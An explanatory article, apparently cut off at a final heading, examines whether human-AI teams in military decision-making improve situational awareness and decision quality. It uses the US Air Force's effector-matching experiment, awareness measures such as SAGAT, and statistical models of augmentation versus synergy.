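# Human-AI Teams in Military Decision-Making: Do They Raise Situational Awareness and Decision Quality?

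## The claim that people and AI decide better together

In military human-AI teaming, one or more people and an AI system work on the same task, and a person makes or approves the decision. Armed forces want it for tasks with more data than a staff can read in time, such as sorting sensor reports, classifying threats, drafting plans and choosing weapons. Supporters expect people working with AI to understand a situation better than they would without it, and to make better decisions than either people or AI would alone.

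### Matching weapons to targets

In July 2025 the US Air Force ran a two-week experiment in Las Vegas on one task, which it calls "match effectors". An effector is anything that can act on a target, such as a fighter, a missile battery, a destroyer or a cyber tool. An air battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons from a control post, receives an order to deal with an identified target and has to find the best available effector.

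According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), battle managers must weigh the type of target, the available friendly forces, the weather and the risk to civilians. One weapon is often not enough. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, described needing two different weapons on separate aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Another participant estimated that the process takes about ten minutes unaided.

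Six companies and a group of Air Force engineers wrote software tools that read the same order, take in battlefield data and produce a ranked list of available effectors, often with reasons for the ranking. The battle manager then chooses from the list.

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who handles capability integration for the Air Force programme behind the experiment, gave the official view in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025): "Human-machine teaming is critical to accelerating the speed and quality of decisions". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes another colonel, who credited machine support with both faster and better decisions. But speed and quality need separate evidence, because a crew can work ten times faster and still make the same share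 of mistakes.

### Awareness and decision quality

The match-effectors software is a decision-support system, which informs, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. The battle manager and the software form a human-AI team. People and software also work on the same decisions in fielded systems such as Maven, which the US military uses to find and process targets.

Situational awareness has a standard definition, which the researcher Mica Endsley published in 1988 and which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US scientific committee's report on AI for military command, adopted. It has three levels. For a battle manager they might look like this:

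- perception: noticing that a new hostile aircraft has appeared, and where;
- comprehension: understanding that it is a bomber heading for a friendly airfield;
- projection: working out that it will be in range of the airfield before the nearest fighter can reach it.

Improving one level of situational awareness may not improve the next. A display that shows every aircraft in the area improves perception but may not help the crew predict what will happen next. Researchers therefore try to test the levels separately, for example by pausing a simulation and questioning the operator.

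Decision quality is how good a decision is by a stated standard, such as agreement with a known right answer or a rating by experts. When matching effectors to targets, the standard might be whether the chosen weapon was available and could destroy the target. Decision quality and situational awareness can differ. An operator who accepts a correct recommendation without looking at the map has made a good decision with poor awareness, and will be poorly prepared if the next recommendation is wrong.

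### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a battle manager alone makes an acceptable choice in 75 of 100 cases, the software alone in 85, and the battle manager using the software in 82. The team makes seven more acceptable choices than the battle manager alone, but three fewer than the software alone.

This is augmentation, which means the team outperforms the human alone, whether or not it outperforms the AI. Synergy is stricter and requires the team to outperform both. In this example, that would take a score of at least 86.

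A battle manager whose software gives good advice 85 times out of 100 can still make only 82 good choices. For example, they might reject nine of the 85 good recommendations and pick something worse, which leaves 76 good choices. If they also correct six of the software's 15 mistakes and miss the other nine, they end up with 82.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than one's own judgement. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing something because the system did not flag it. *The System and the Singularity*, a military commentary from the Modern War Institute, describes how automation bias can start when automation becomes just complex enough that people stop trying to understand it and fall back on "unearned trust". The example shows that one operator can do both. Synergy here depends on correcting more mistakes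 by the software than the operator introduces. Had the battle manager caught ten mistakes and rejected only five good recommendations, the team would have scored 90.

The relevant comparison depends on the commander's options. If law or policy requires a person to approve every strike, the AI cannot act alone, and a rise from 75 to 82 is a real improvement. If the commander could hand the task over to the machine, the AI's solo score of 85 matters too. Measuring that score requires a three-arm comparison of the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same task. The final demonstrations in Las Vegas, as the Department of War describes them, compared only human-only and human-machine performance, a design that can establish augmentation but cannot detect synergy.

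### How the claim developed

The idea predates the machines needed to carry it out. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider, an American psychologist, had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. In his military example, a commander who had to formulate a problem, wait a week for the computer and then read a 20-foot printout would find the battle over before the second step of the planning had begun.

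Licklider's claim was more modest than the one armed forces now make. He expected the partnership to work "much more effectively than man alone", which is augmentation. He thought it would also outdo the computers of 1960, but he conceded "dominance" in thinking to those of the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much problem-solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

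The stronger claim owes much to chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the following year he helped launch a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Hear Ye's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) reproduces Kasparov's account, in which teams of human and machine showed synergy by dominating even the strongest computers.

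ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs who used three computers. Their US ratings of 1685 and 1398 were far below grandmaster level, yet they beat teams of strong grandmasters who also had computers. Their win is evidence that skill in using computers can outweigh skill at chess, but it is much weaker evidence about how a team compares with a computer on its own.

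Ten years later, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, was promoting the "third offset strategy", a plan to use technology to make up for the growing strength of Russia and China. In a November 2015 conversation, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), he called the amateurs' win a bigger deal than Deep Blue's. He said human-machine collaboration was meant to help people make "better decisions faster". His example was the F-35 aircraft, which gathers and analyses sensor data and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. A month later, in a speech published by CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, he spoke of "man-machine symbiosis on the battlefield".

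Others went further. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) quoted Jason Matheny, head of the US intelligence community's research agency, on a "popular theory" that a mediocre chess player with a mediocre program can beat any grandmaster and any top computer. Work himself made exceptions in the December speech for cyber defence and some air defence, which he said move too fast for a human operator. He pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically determines which incoming rockets to ignore.

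By then the chess example was already out of date. The tournament series that the amateurs had won held its last event in about 2008, going by the dates in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical comparison of the two. Engines kept improving until they far outplayed any person. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that in mixed teams, often called centaurs, the human usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and seldom added any chess judgement. A program now makes that decision too.

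Synergy in chess lasted until people no longer knew anything useful that the engines did not. War may be different, mainly because chess players can see the whole board and the rules stay fixed, whereas a battle manager works with missing or false information and with rules of engagement that can change during the fight. Work argued that algorithms rely on old data while an enemy keeps changing strategy, but this cannot be the whole difference, because a chess opponent also thinks and adapts.

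The National Academies made the claim conditional. Their committee wrote that an effective human-AI team "raises performance beyond that of either entity", which is synergy by another name. It also noted that people commonly assume this result, and judged that it would not come about unless the people in the team can:

- understand and predict what the AI system will do;
- develop an appropriate level of trust in it;
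- make accurate decisions based on its input;
- exert control over it in a timely and appropriate way.

The committee had reason to be cautious, because three decades of research had found that people are poor at monitoring complex automation and can lose awareness and manual skill while doing so.

### Why a team might do better, and why it might not

The argument that people and AI decide better together depends on their having different strengths. A National Academies committee listed computational speed and large memory as the machine's strengths, and key decisions and adaptive planning as the human's. It also thought that AI would remain too brittle to operate alone in many complex and novel situations. The committee formed that view before the large advances in AI of the past four years, and this part of the argument is the most likely to become outdated, as it did in chess.

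The Las Vegas experiment illustrates what AI can contribute. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A ranked list of options from every service can include one he would not have considered. But he also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software is therefore most useful to him when it recommends systems he doesn't know well, but he is also least able to check those recommendations.

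The National Academies reject a premise of the argument from difference, that a person can judge the AI's advice independently. They say the AI's accuracy directly affects what people decide, so people are not "independent adjudicators" of its recommendations. Whether a person and an AI together decide better than the better of the two alone depends on how much their errors overlap and on whether anyone can tell which of them is right in a given case.

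Some military research defines human-AI teaming in a way that assumes it is beneficial. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, define it as a partnership that combines the complementary strengths of people and AI. They then simulated an operator and an AI system planning a strike on an air-defence network, using equations that link trust, workload, shared awareness and the authority given to the AI. The partnership improved for the first 30 simulated minutes, but trust then collapsed under high uncertainty and the plan's military advantage turned negative. Because no people took part and the researchers chose the equations and starting values, the simulation can illustrate how a team might fail but cannot show how often real teams do.

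### Is "team" the right word?

Not everyone accepts that a person supervising software is part of a team. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement back to the 1960s, when Licklider wrote of the computer as a colleague and the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated it as part of a system for extending human abilities. (Tong calls Engelbart's approach "augmentation", which there refers to a philosophy of design and not to a result in a test.)

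The best-known critic today is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers terms such as "supertool" and "tele-bot". In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he warns against the wish to make machines seem human. In a remark quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, he suggests that the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate human abilities when they could be exploiting what computers do differently. He also argues that a tool clearly has a user who is responsible for it, and that more automation does not have to mean less control. Tong's example is the modern digital camera, which automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

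The National Academies considered these objections and kept the word. The committee pointed out that armed forces already work with dogs and other animals, so a teammate need not be human. It also said that teammates need not have equal authority, and that the human should generally be in charge. A team is defined by interdependence. A soldier relies on a helmet or a map, but neither is a teammate because neither has a role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's. The committee accepted that the AI of the time fell well short of being an effective teammate, and valued the term partly as a goal for designers.

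The match-effectors software may not meet that test, because it produces a list and the battle manager picks from it, with little of the mutual support that the committee had in mind. Much of the research studies similar arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that in 18 of them the person's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. Games were the most common setting, and only seven of the papers dealt with aviation, military or space tasks. The experiments differed so much in how people and AI depended on each other, divided up roles and communicated that Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one kind of team apply to another. For example, results from a game in which a person and an AI cook soup together may reveal very little about how a battle manager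 works with a ranked list of weapons.

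## How situational awareness and decision quality are measured

Researchers can't observe situational awareness directly, so they infer it from an operator's answers to questions, from ratings, or from signals such as eye movements. These methods often give different results for the same person. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring it, most with limited evidence that they measure awareness. Whether an AI tool appears to improve awareness can therefore depend on the measure used.

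### Freezing the simulation

The best-tested tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley published in 1988. Before the experiment, researchers and experienced operators work out what a person needs to know to do the job, and write questions about it. The operator then works through a simulated scenario. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask a batch of questions, which the operator has to answer from memory. In an air-defence scenario they might ask:

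- perception: how many hostile aircraft are within 100 kilometres of the airfield?
- comprehension: which of them is the greatest threat to the airfield?
- projection: will that aircraft be in range of the airfield within two minutes?

The simulation then restarts, and the researchers mark the answers against what was really happening. The simulator's records give the number of aircraft, but experts who know the whole scenario have to decide which one is the greatest threat.

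Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes in each scenario, three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions at each freeze. They also advise against adding the scores for the different levels together. A crew that scores nine out of ten for perception and three for projection has the same total as a crew that scores six for each, but the two crews need different help.

SAGAT's main limitation is that nobody can freeze a real battle. Its scores also depend heavily on the questions asked. If researchers testing an AI tool ask only about things the tool displays, the crew using it will probably score well even if they have missed other things. Some critics add that the questions may change what operators pay attention to afterwards.

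### Asking during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while the task continues and their screens stay on. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried it on 12 air traffic control instructors. They called each instructor's landline during a simulation and asked, for example, which of two aircraft was lower, or whether two aircraft would come into conflict. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer the question.

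The main SPAM score is the time taken to answer, on the reasoning that a controller with good awareness doesn't need to memorise every call sign but knows where to find one quickly. However, operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so researchers may miss the moments when awareness is worst. The questions can also interfere with the task. Moens and colleagues cite a review by Endsley in which SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11.

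### Why self-ratings can mislead

Asking operators how aware they were is much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate things such as how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had to spare and how well they understood it. Researchers can use the same scales for any task, including a live exercise.

But operators cannot report what they failed to notice. A battle manager who has missed a bomber may feel as well informed as if there were no bomber. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues describe found no significant correlation between SART ratings and answers to SAGAT or SPAM questions. In one study, people with higher SART ratings answered questions about the situation less accurately but were more confident in their answers.

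Self-rated awareness can rise while measured awareness falls. Suppose a crew starts using software that ranks threats well. The crew wins more engagements, and people who have just done well may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor. The crew also has less reason to follow each aircraft themselves, so they answer fewer questions correctly when the screens go blank. Researchers who used only SART would conclude that the software had improved awareness.

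Self-ratings are still useful alongside SAGAT because comparing the two reveals overconfidence. This matters because operators who don't realize they have lost track of the situation won't know to go back and check.

### Eye-tracking and body signals

Sensors are attractive for real operations because they don't interrupt the operator. But an eye-tracker can show that a battle manager looked at a bomber without showing that they recognised it as a threat. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between any eye-tracking measure and scores from SAGAT or a variant of it.

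Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict people's scores on a situational awareness test using six kinds of sensor, including eye-tracking and electrodes that record brain activity. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Thirty-one people flew a simplified aircraft simulation for 24 minutes, and the researchers froze it 12 times to ask 18 yes-or-no questions. On the researchers' scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Their predictions reached 0.36 for awareness as a whole, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The failure to predict comprehension is a serious gap because operators need comprehension to judge whether an AI's recommendation makes sense.

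Body signals also change with stress and workload, which researchers usually measure separately with a questionnaire. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an experiment on operating unmanned vehicles. A tool that reduces workload might therefore improve awareness, but a drop in workload does not show that awareness has improved.

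### Scoring decisions

Some decisions have a right answer, such as whether to label a simulated aircraft hostile or civilian. Researchers can score these by the percentage correct, but they also need to count missed threats and false alarms separately. If 95 of 100 aircraft are civilian, an operator who labels all of them civilian is 95% accurate but misses every hostile one.

Most military planning problems have no single right answer, so researchers can ask experts to rate the plans, as the US Air Force has done in its exercises. The ratings are more convincing if several experts work separately and don't know which plans involved AI.

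Two reasonable standards can also rank the same people differently. In the air traffic control experiment, an expert counted each controller's shortcomings and the actions the controller still had to take when the scenario ended. Fewer was better on both counts, so the two should have risen together if the standards agreed. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises.) Across four scenarios, the correlations were −0.47, −0.05, 0.11 and 0.14. With only 12 controllers these figures are rough, but they provide no evidence that the two standards agreed.

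Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly left fewer actions undone, while those who did better on questions about the present left more. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. But the groups were tiny. The four controllers who were good only on the present left an average of 24 actions undone, and the two who were good only on the future left eight. If the pattern is real, a display that draws attention to the current situation could make some operators less efficient.

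A battle's result alone is a poor measure of a team, because luck affects it. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to measure awareness as well, so that instructors can tell a competent team from a lucky one.

### More options in less time

Armed forces also want to know how many courses of action a team can produce, and how quickly. A course of action is a candidate plan that a staff offers to a commander.

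Suppose a staff writes three plans in an hour, and each has a 50% chance of being sound. Software writes ten plans in a minute, each with a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one plan is sound is:

- staff: 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%;
- software: 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The longer list is barely more likely to contain a sound plan. A commander who cannot tell which plans are sound and picks at random gets a sound one 20% of the time from the software and 50% of the time from the staff. To do better, someone has to check all ten of the software's plans, which uses up some of the time the software saved. The 89% is probably also too high, because ten plans from one program are likely to share faults.

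Extra options improve a decision only if one of them is better than anything on the shorter list and the commander recognises that it is. Speed is valuable when delay is harmful, since even an excellent plan is useless once the bomber has reached the airfield.

### Does better awareness mean better performance?

If awareness strongly predicted performance, researchers could measure awareness instead of scoring decisions, which is difficult. The main defence of SAGAT and SPAM comes from two reviews by Mica Endsley, published in 2020 and 2021. According to a summary by Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had expected in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. Endsley also found that both methods predicted performance, and that SAGAT scores did not depend on working memory, despite a common worry that blanking the screens would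 make them do so.

Endsley invented SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues found evidence for its validity only in her reviews. However, those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley calculated the link between situational awareness and performance. She gave a paper the top score if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation between the two, regardless of how many other correlations it reported. When she averaged the correlations, she left out those that were neither significant nor close to it.

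Most of the papers reported several correlations, which makes it easy to find at least one that is significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a paper with 24 participants and three correlations has a 79% chance of doing so, even if the true correlation is only 0.29. When they used all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

Endsley left results out on the grounds that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. This is fair, since knowing a tanker's fuel level will not help anyone identify a bomber. But a result that is not significant can still be relevant, and researchers should exclude irrelevant comparisons before seeing the results.

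A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 correlations between situational awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, which means that differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so people with better awareness perform much better in some settings and no better or slightly worse in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive link.

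The true correlation may be higher than 0.26, because imprecise measurement lowers the measured correlation. If 40% of the variation in awareness scores and in performance scores were random noise, a true correlation of 0.43 would show up as 0.26. Moens and colleagues found little evidence on how consistent SAGAT scores are, and it was mixed.

The relationship may also be curved. Mansikka and colleagues studied 39 F/A-18 pilots, who flew simulated battles in groups of four. Groups with a more accurate picture of the situation did better on some measures of kills and losses, but each further gain in accuracy helped less than the one before. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it can understate a curved relationship.

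Even so, a gain in awareness may produce only a small gain in performance. Suppose an AI tool greatly improves an average operator's awareness, raising it above that of 84% of their colleagues. If greater awareness causes better performance, a correlation of 0.26 implies that the operator would then outperform only about 60% of them. Performance might not improve at all if the correlation exists only because experienced people are both more aware and better at deciding. Researchers who find that an AI tool improves awareness therefore still need to test whether it improves decisions.

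### Awareness shared with an AI

Team awareness is the combined awareness of all members, and shared awareness is the part they have in common. Researchers can measure both by freezing a simulation, questioning everyone and comparing the answers. Mansikka and colleagues avoided the freeze by interviewing pilots after the flight about critical moments and checking their answers against recordings. This method would also work after a live exercise, although hindsight may affect what pilots remember.

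Both methods are harder to use with an AI. Researchers can check whether an aircraft is in the system's data, which roughly corresponds to perception. But if the software only labels the aircraft "hostile, 92%", it is unclear what would count as comprehension. A language model can answer SAGAT questions in words, but its answers may not reflect how it reached its recommendation.

Agreement between the person and the AI is also hard to interpret. If a battle manager takes their whole picture of the situation from the software, the two will agree almost perfectly, even when the software mislabels an airliner as a bomber. Researchers therefore have to compare both the person's picture and the software's with the actual situation. They also need to ask the person about the AI itself, such as which sensors it is using and when it is likely to fail.

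Some researchers treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, machines and displays, and map where each piece of information is held and how it moves. Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring awareness this way. Salmon's older review, *Situation awareness measurement*, concluded that no valid and reliable measure yet existed even for conventional military command systems.

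Researchers who score each member must decide how to combine the scores. For personality traits, Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, describe using the average, the spread or the lowest member's score. The choice matters for situational awareness too. If the AI gets ten out of ten questions right and the battle manager gets four, the average is seven, even though the battle manager, who has to approve the strike, got most of the questions wrong.

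## When a combined judgement can beat the better of its two parts

A person and an AI can together beat the better of the two if:

- they make different mistakes, so that one is often right where the other is wrong;
- they are similarly skilled, or the team gives more weight to the better judge;
- something shows which of them is more likely to be right in a particular case.

Two simple mathematical models show how much these conditions matter. One treats the team as combining two noisy measurements, and the other treats it as a person accepting or rejecting advice. (Much of this research uses the word "complementarity" for synergy.)

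### Combining two noisy judgements

Suppose a battle manager and an AI each score a radar contact for how hostile it looks. Hostile aircraft score higher than civilian ones on average, but the scores vary enough for the two groups to overlap. Signal detection theory measures a judge's sensitivity, d, as the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied the theory to people who monitor a cockpit or power plant with help from an automatic alarm.

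If half the contacts are hostile and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge with sensitivity d is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A sensitivity of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing, and a sensitivity of 2 gives 84%.

Let d1 be the battle manager's sensitivity and d2 the AI's. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is high if they tend to overrate the same contacts. The best possible combination of their scores has a sensitivity d, where:

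d² = (d1² + d2² − 2 × r × d1 × d2) / (1 − r²)

If d1 is 1.5 and d2 is 2, the battle manager alone is right 77% of the time and the AI alone 84%. The best combination is right:

- 89% of the time if their errors are independent (r = 0);
- 85% of the time if r = 0.5;
- 84% of the time if r = 0.75, which is no better than the AI alone.

Independent errors partly cancel out when the team adds the scores, while the real difference between hostile and civilian aircraft adds up. The gain disappears when r reaches d1/d2, which is 0.75 here. (Above that point the formula gives a small gain again, but only if the team subtracts part of the battle manager's score to remove the error that both share. No real crew is likely to do this.)

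Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) say in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between two judges' errors is above a certain threshold, no way of combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the better judge. This threshold is not reliable. Its formula is an approximation for judges who do little better than guessing, and it implies the opposite of the paper's claim that near-perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors. In the signal detection model, two equally skilled judges do better together than either does alone at any correlation below 1.

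How far people and AI make the same errors depends on the task and the system. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks identify objects in distorted photographs, then combined their answers statistically. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from a second person, even when the network was less accurate than either. (Their test was whether the mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is not the same as synergy.)

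Language models may make more human-like errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of two versions of GPT-5, which is no longer a current model. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Asking the models for contrarian reasoning lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34. But the contrarian prompt on the social science predictions was the only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task tested that turned a positive correlation negative.

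### Giving each judge the right weight

Now suppose the battle manager is much weaker, with a d1 of 0.5, and the errors are independent. The battle manager alone is right 60% of the time. If the team gives both scores equal weight, its sensitivity is (0.5 + 2)/√2, or about 1.77, and it is right 81% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the AI alone. The best weighting, which counts the AI's score four times as heavily as the battle manager's, raises the team's accuracy only to 84.9%.

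With equal weights and independent errors, the battle manager helps only if their sensitivity is more than 41% of the AI's. In this example, they would need to be right at least 66% of the time on their own. Something similar happens with pairs of people. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* replicated an earlier finding that working together makes two people better at detecting a faint pattern if they are similarly good at it, but worse if their abilities differ.

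Teams often give the wrong weight to each judgement. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report to the US Air Force's research office, found that people took account of how skilled, biased and correlated their sources were, but not always in the best way. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, gave people an aid that was right about 93% of the time (a sensitivity of 3) and reported how certain it was. The teams still performed close to the level of the least efficient methods of combining judgements that McCarley considered, and were much less efficient than pairs of people. The main reason was that people relied too little on the aid. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly poor efficiency when people used an automated aid to compare faces.

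A team can also give different weights to different types of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give an example with two equally common types. The figures are losses, which measure how bad the errors are, so lower is better. The team gives the person 25% of the weight on type A and 75% on type B:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
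| Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team is worse than the better judge on each type, but it beats both overall because each judge does badly on the type the other handles well. In another version, Donahue and colleagues keep the averages and the weights the same but make each judge more consistent across the two types. The team's loss then rises to 0.53, higher than the AI's loss alone.

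A team can also show synergy overall and still do worse than the unaided person on one type of case, as it does here on type B (0.46 for the team, 0.35 for the person). If type B were airliners that had strayed off course, a crew could make better decisions on average with the AI and still shoot down more airliners.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

With most decision-support systems, the person accepts or rejects a recommendation instead of blending two scores. Take the earlier example of a battle manager who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. In 400 decisions:

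- both are right in 255;
- only the AI is right in 85;
- only the battle manager is right in 45;
- neither is right in 15.

If the battle manager never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, and the team gets nothing right that both got wrong, then:

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × (rate of accepting right advice) + P(only human right) × (rate of rejecting wrong advice)

The two rates apply only to cases in which the battle manager and the AI disagree. A battle manager who accepts 55% of the right advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice gets about 338 decisions right, or 84.4%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone would get 340 right. If the battle manager accepts 80% of the right advice instead, the team gets 359 right, or 89.8%, which is synergy. The team matches the AI alone when the battle manager accepts 49 of the 85 pieces of right advice,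 or 58%.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is the more accurate of the two, and the team keeps every answer on which they agree, the team is more accurate than the AI alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong. The battle manager who accepted 55% of the right advice made 36 good overrides and about 38 bad ones. The manager accepted most of the right advice and rejected most of the wrong advice, which meets the paper's definition of appropriate reliance, but the team still did not beat the AI alone.

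Augmentation is much easier to achieve. This battle manager could go from 75% to 85% by accepting all of the AI's advice, without exercising any judgement. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found an improvement over unaided people mainly because the AI was better than the people it advised.

Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven sets of medical decisions, five of which used a simulated AI. Doctors assisted by AI were more accurate than unaided doctors in all seven sets, but more accurate than the AI alone in only three. Unaided doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three sets and less accurate in the other four.

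In the four sets without synergy, doctors whose first diagnosis was right rejected 85% to 91% of the wrong advice, while those whose first diagnosis was wrong accepted only 16% to 41% of the right advice. These counts suggest that synergy was missing because doctors seldom let the AI correct their mistakes. The paper instead attributes the lack of synergy to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. All of the doctors had to give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

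### Knowing who is right in a given case

A battle manager who knows only that the AI is right 85% of the time and that they themselves are right 75% of the time should follow the AI every time. To do better than the AI, they need information about the specific case.

Confidence is one source of such information. On the most distorted photographs in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the combined answers were right 64% of the time when the statistical model used only the answers. Adding the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 69%, and also adding the network's confidence raised it to 72%. It reached 75% when the model also took account of which objects people and networks tended to get wrong.

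Confidence ratings help only if people and AI are more confident when they are right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists well-calibrated confidence as one of two conditions for a team to outperform its better member, including when the person is less accurate than a language model.

The person may also know something that the AI does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg can safely overrule it. Similarly, a battle manager who hears over the radio that a friendly aircraft has lost its transponder has a good reason to reject the AI's label of "hostile". But people can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions and override the AI without good reason.

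On a new task, a staff may not know how accurate the AI is overall. Byun and Wilder show that a person can still be sure of gaining from the AI if its output has a minimum link to the truth and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that it tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high. If the correlation is positive, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person. In either case, the guarantee covers only augmentation, which is an improvement over the person alone and not necessarily over the AI alone.

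### When the staff and the AI read the same database

A staff and an AI that work from the same database can still interpret it differently, but a mistake in the data is likely to mislead both. In the reliance example, suppose that shared data raises the number of cases that both get wrong from 15 to 45, while each remains as accurate as before. The AI alone is then right in 55 cases, and the battle manager alone in 15. A battle manager who rejects 80% of the wrong advice now has to accept 78% of the right advice to match the AI's accuracy, up from 58%. Even if the battle manager chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, the team would be right in only 89% of cases, down from 96%.

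*Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which a person and an automatic alarm watched for faults using information that was independent, partly shared or fully dependent. The more their information depended on the same sources, the worse the pair was at telling faults from normal operation.

Shared data also makes agreement between human and AI misleading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that applies equally well to radar contacts. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and the battle manager and the AI each flag 70% of hostile contacts and 1% of the rest. A flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance that the contact is hostile. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83%. But if they always react to the same data in the same way, the second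 flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, though a battle manager who assumes independence will believe it is 83%.

The other conditions depend less on the database. A staff can learn how much weight to give the AI by recording when the AI was right and when its own judgement was, as long as it eventually finds out what was true. It can also look for evidence the AI has not seen, for example by calling a unit in the area or requesting another sensor pass. Checking the AI's recommendation against the database it came from can catch an error in the AI's reasoning but not an error in the data.

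### As the AI outgrows the staff

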